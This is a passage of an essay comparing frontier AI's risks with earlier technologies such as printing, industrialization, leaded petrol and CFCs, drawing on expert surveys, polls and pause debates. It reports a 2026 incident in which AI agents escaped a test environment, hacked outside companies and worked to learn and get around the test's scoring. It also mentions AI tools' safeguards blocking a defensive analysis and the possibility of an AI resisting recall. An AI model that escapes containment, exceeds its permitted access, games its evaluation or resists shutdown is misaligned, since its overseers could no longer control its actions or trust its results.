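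## How frontier AI compares with the earlier cases

The calculations by Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom require a numerical estimate of the risk from AI, and no estimate is widely accepted. The argument from past gambles doesn't need one, because it groups AI with earlier technologies whose results we already know. How useful that comparison is depends on how closely AI resembles those technologies.

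### A normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most careful case that frontier AI closely resembles earlier innovations. They call AI normal, as electricity is, and mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it.

The prediction depends on how technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, and Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with lawyers. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. On this view, most recent advances in AI are inventions, and diffusion is still a long way off. Diffusion takes time because people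 have to reorganize their work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor in the 1890s gained little. The big gains came about thirty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings.

If AI follows this path, the answers to the five questions will look much like those for industrialization. Thousands of firms will make the decisions, most harms will appear gradually and in public, and regulators will have time to respond. Society would recover, but the prediction isn't wholly comforting, because Manchester's workers suffered under a technology that was also normal in this sense.

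*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep it safe through control without alignment. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that people like the essay because they want it to be true, and admits to wanting it too. This isn't evidence against the essay, because many things people want to be true are true.

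A more serious problem is that slow diffusion protects people only from harms that arise when customers use AI. A company that builds a new system can use it for its own research the same day, before any customer adopts it. The most alarming AI accident of 2026 happened during a company's internal test.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who is happy to trade the known world for progress takes the comparison with electricity further, arguing that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. People who want to pause AI often say that they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI. The writer answers that AI able to do human work could raise economic growth tenfold or more and would then drive nearly all of it, so pausing AI would mean pausing progress itself.

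Comparing frontier AI to electricity leaves out the danger, which is what the two sides of the debate over a pause disagree about. Pausing electrification in 1880 would have been a mistake, because it would have delayed electric light, refrigeration and much of modern medicine, and nobody had reason to think that a bigger generator might kill everyone. If the typical electrical engineer had put the chance of that at one in ten, stopping to find out would have looked sensible, even if it meant more years of gaslight.

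A pause on building more capable systems would also leave the existing ones in use. One commenter on the essay expects growth to rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, because people would keep adapting it to new tasks. Another points out that most pause proposals would limit the supply of advanced chips, which would also slow robotics. A pause would therefore cause a real loss, though a much smaller one than doing without electricity.

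### Other people's worlds

The forum writer also denies that the danger is new. Farmers destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures through war, slavery and displacement. Their members had no idea of a common humanity, so they lost everything that counted as the world to them, although the world carried on for outsiders. The writer thinks human extinction would likewise end one story within a larger one, in which digital people go on making discoveries and loving each other.

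The writer's account of the hunter-gatherers is largely true, but it counts against the conclusion. The destruction of those cultures was a terrible wrong, even though other people survived. It was less complete than extinction, because many foragers joined farming communities, and most Europeans today have some forager ancestry. The end of a culture was a catastrophe for its members, but humanity could recover from the loss because people remained who could learn from it and condemn it, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to do either.

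The writer can reply that someone would be left, namely the AI systems. Matthew Barnett argues on the same forum that preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He would see value in satisfying an advanced AI's preferences even if he strongly disagreed with its values, and he doubts that human nature is kinder than an unaligned AI would be.

If AI systems can have experiences, their welfare matters, and a definition of catastrophe that ignored it would be too narrow. But nobody knows whether they can, and a future full of busy machines that feel nothing would contain no love or joy. Even if the machines flourished, that would not justify replacing people with them, just as a landlord who kills a family can't defend himself by showing that happier tenants moved in. The AI systems might well be glad to exist, but that would show no more about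 whether the gamble was justified than does the gladness of a man who owes his birth to the Manchester mills. The forum writer expects and hopes for peaceful coexistence. Barnett's argument is a good reason to share the world with AI systems that turn out to matter, but not to risk the lives of everyone now alive.

### Can people recover from a failure?

The most important difference between AI and the earlier technologies would be that AI's worst failure might leave nobody to recover. Events in 2026 give evidence for and against this risk. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).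 OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and get around it, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports.

People did recover from the incident. Hugging Face contained the agents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI later announced that it was postponing the release of a more powerful model, according to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept releasing other new models as they competed for customers.

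Governments can also withdraw some AI systems far more easily than they could have withdrawn the printing press. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. Governments can do this when a company runs a model on computers it controls, but nobody can recall an open model, because anyone can download and copy it.

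The details of the July recovery are less reassuring. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American AI tools, the tools' safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which contained the agents where humans could not, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. The defence depended on an AI system that roughly matched the attackers, and might fail against a system well ahead of anything the defenders had. The agents were also trying to do well in a test, not to avoid a shutdown. Unlike Cutter's contaminated polio vaccine, an AI system with a reason to stay in operation might resist being recalled.

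The incident is still better evidence about AI than years of uneventful use, because the agents pursued a goal by means nobody had intended, which would also be a cause of the failure people fear most. Smaller disasters may also lead people to act before a larger one. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panellists expected such events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

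Others doubt that an unrecoverable failure is a serious prospect. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, and that predictions of extinction come with few details to check. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could manage the delicate physical work of producing a deadly virus.

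Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the details are missing because any route to extinction that people can now fully describe is one that doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. He grants that it is reasonable to ask for a detailed argument. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could explain which materials would undergo fission and why the reaction would run away. People who warn about superintelligence have no explanation that specific. Nielsen's point explains why the details are missing but doesn't supply them, so nobody has either demonstrated or ruled out an unrecoverable failure. Even as an open possibility, such a failure sets AI apart from steam engines, vaccines and leaded petrol, which never gave anyone good reason to fear human extinction.

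### Warnings from the builders

The mill owners of 1800 had no forecast of what their mills would do, and the physicists at the Trinity test had calculated that the chance of igniting the air was practically nil. By contrast, some builders of frontier AI warn in public that it may kill everyone, while their companies keep building it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

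In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints much of the text). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), although Information Age wrote that they begged the government to slow AI down.

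Several groups have also collected estimates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers individual insiders' estimates.

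| Who answered | What they estimated | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, from Portfolio | Human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Expert panel, from Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| Experts, from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | A catastrophe by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
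| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction, with no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These people were answering different questions. A single hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so the experts who rated the 24 risks could call something a catastrophe even if it fell far short of extinction. Hubinger says the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, so his figure depends on what companies build next.

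The samples are weak too. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon. Palisade says it recruited people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. Critics of its previous survey objected that writing papers about AI doesn't give anyone special knowledge of the future. Portfolio notes that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. However, a person can worry more about deepfakes and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

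Researchers agree even less about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% preferred a faster pace over the next five years, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in what seems to be the same poll favour slowing or stopping. With 103 respondents, both figures are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

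These estimates are all judgements, and they may be too high. But whether a choice was reasonable depends on what people could know when they made it, and AI companies know that half the researchers in the largest recent survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. Ignorance partly excuses the people who burned coal in 1900, but AI companies don't have that excuse. This is a clear difference from industrialization and printing, but a smaller one from leaded petrol and from fossil fuels after 1990, whose producers had also been warned.

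### A few companies and everyone else

The experts who rated the 24 risks judged AI users and the general public to be among the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. So in their view, the people most exposed to the risks don't make the decisions about them.

Polls suggest that the public would prefer more caution. The polling firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six rich countries in September 2026, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Between 45% and 51% wanted to pause the development of more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% wanted to continue. In the United States, 68% of likely voters told Data for Progress that they would support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, but both the pollster and the bill's sponsors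 are progressive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it. Answers to such questions shift with the wording, but none of the three polls found a majority in favor of companies continuing at full speed.

A few companies make the main decisions about frontier AI, which makes it harder to defend morally than printing, where each person risked a little and decided mostly for himself. But having few companies to deal with can also help governments, as it did with CFCs. A handful of AI companies would be much easier to restrain than the millions of people who burn coal or own a car. Open models weaken this advantage, because a company that gives a model away no longer controls what happens to it.

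### Months instead of decades

Parliament took about thirty years to act on the death rates in Manchester, and the city's people could still benefit when it did. Some researchers think AI will leave much less time. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that they could keep it under control. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that when AI systems do most of the research on AI, years of advances might fit into months or less. The paper predicts this automation within a few years but treats an intelligence explosion as uncertain.

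*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects the evidence for an acceleration. In April 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's models of the year before. Anthropic's researchers believed that the model made them about four times as productive, which the paper considers a likely overstatement. Much of this evidence comes from companies that benefit from impressive numbers. The program Darwin Gödel Machine can already propose and test improvements to itself, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cautions that such results don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

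In 2016, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In 2024, they gave an earlier date, 2042. But when asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that neither date is reliable.

If 2042 is roughly right and governments took 13 years from the July 2026 letter to limit AI, as they did from the first warning about CFCs, they would finish in 2039, three years before that date. At the pace of leaded petrol, they would be much too late. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that anything that depends on customers changing their habits will take decades. Inside the companies, speed may turn out to be a very large difference from the earlier cases, but the evidence is still early.

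### Systems that act on their own

Unlike a spinning machine, frontier AI can leave people wondering what it is trying to do. The nearest earlier case is live smallpox, which kept spreading from Zabdiel Boylston's patients after he had inoculated them. The July agents did something close to studying a quarantine and working out how to get round it, which a virus doesn't do. By 2026 companies were also letting AI agents answer email, compare insurance plans and negotiate contracts, and David Krueger, who heads the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that "we are handing over more and more power to it."

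Unlike earlier technologies, an AI system could have goals of its own, but this difference may matter less than it seems. Nielsen thinks the basic issue is how much power a system gives whoever directs it, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult. He worries about "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe, and he expects superintelligence to bring their discovery closer. If he is right, solving the control problem would still leave the risk that Bostrom illustrates with his urn of inventions, that we will discover a technology that destroys civilization. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel most often expected the first major harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which it could make without goals of its own,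 and from cyberattacks.

### Could the builders wait?

In Boston in 1721, people had to decide quickly whether to inoculate, because smallpox was already in the town. The scientists who built the atomic bomb thought they were in a race with Germany. Nothing comparable forces anyone to build a more capable AI system this year. Ageing and disease kill people every day, as Bostrom insists, but they did so before AI too, and building AI faster would save these people only if AI could cure them.

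Fear of being overtaken drives the companies building frontier AI. Each might be glad if all of them slowed down but expects to lose if it slows alone, a situation game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Altman said after the July incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and Altman agreed. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

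Irving thinks the companies overstate how much this is a problem of coordination, since any of them could stop on its own. The history of CFCs partly supports him. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and American industry survived. But spray cans had cheap substitutes, and nobody thought that leading the world in making them would let a country dominate it. By contrast, nearly half of Donald Trump's voters told Public First that the United States must not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead means taking risks.

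So the builders could wait, in the sense that delay would harm them much less than it harmed an unprotected Bostonian in an epidemic. Whether they will wait depends on politics, and Cowen's 2023 doubts about that still carry weight. But his view that nobody can slow AI development looks much less convincing now that the heads of two leading companies say they want to slow it.

### The cases side by side

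| Case | What did people know at the time? | Who decided? | Who paid? | Who gained? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Almost nothing | Thousands of printers, writers and readers | Perhaps the victims of religious wars | Mostly later readers | Not the technology, but survivors recovered |
| Industrialization | Little at first, the death rates by the 1840s | Inventors, owners and Parliament | Workers, enslaved and colonized people | Owners, then descendants | Not the technology, but much of the harm |
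| Vaccination | The results of small trials | Doctors and families, later governments | A few patients and, with live smallpox, their neighbours | The patients and everyone born later | Yes, by withdrawing a vaccine |
| Nuclear power | The hazards, but not the odds | Governments and utilities | Victims of accidents and evacuations, guardians of the waste | People who breathed cleaner air | The reactors, but not the waste |
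| Nuclear weapons | The destructive power, and that the air would almost certainly not ignite | A few scientists and governments | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and anyone a future war would reach | Perhaps everyone, if they kept the peace | Most of the weapons, but not the knowledge |
| Fossil fuels | Little in 1900, a great deal by 1990 | Companies, governments and billions of users | Mostly people born later in hot countries | Users and their heirs | The burning, but not the warming for centuries |
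| Leaded petrol | A clear warning in 1925 | A few companies, with government consent | Children | Drivers and manufacturers | The petrol, but not the lost IQ points |
| CFCs | A mechanism in 1974, the loss in 1985 | About twenty companies, then governments | People under a thinner ozone layer | Users of refrigerators and spray cans | Yes, over several decades |
| Frontier AI | Warnings from its builders, with the odds in dispute | A few companies, with some government control | Unknown, and possibly everyone | Companies and users so far | Models on company computers, but not open copies or an extinction |

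Knowledge of AI's risks in 2026 is most like knowledge of CFCs' risks in 1974, when scientists had described how the harm would happen but nobody had measured it. Chemists, however, could test each step of the ozone reactions in a laboratory, whereas nobody can run such tests on an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

Of the earlier cases, the atomic bomb most resembles frontier AI in who makes the decisions. A few people made the decisions about the bomb in a hurry, with a rival in mind, and some of them understood that everyone was at stake. They answered to a government at war, whereas the AI companies answer mainly to their investors.

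Who is harmed depends on how AI develops. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it will be people whose skills stop being worth much, as happened to textile workers in the 1810s. If Hubinger is right, the closest comparison is nuclear war, which would also kill people whose countries never wanted the weapons. The gains from AI so far resemble those of early industrialization, with large returns for the owners and a promise of more for everyone later. If AI lengthens lives, as Bostrom hopes, it would be more like vaccination, where the people who take the risk also get the benefit.

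AI is most like nuclear weapons in how far it can be undone. Governments can shut down large models as they can dismantle warheads, but the knowledge of how to build them remains, and the worst failure might be irreparable. This similarity will last only for a while. People don't rely on warheads in daily life, but by 1850 Britain could not have given up its mills because millions of people depended on them. Switching off the most capable AI systems in 2026 would be expensive and unpopular, but people managed without them a year or two earlier. As hospitals, banks and power grids rely more on AI each year, it will become harder to give up, as coal did.
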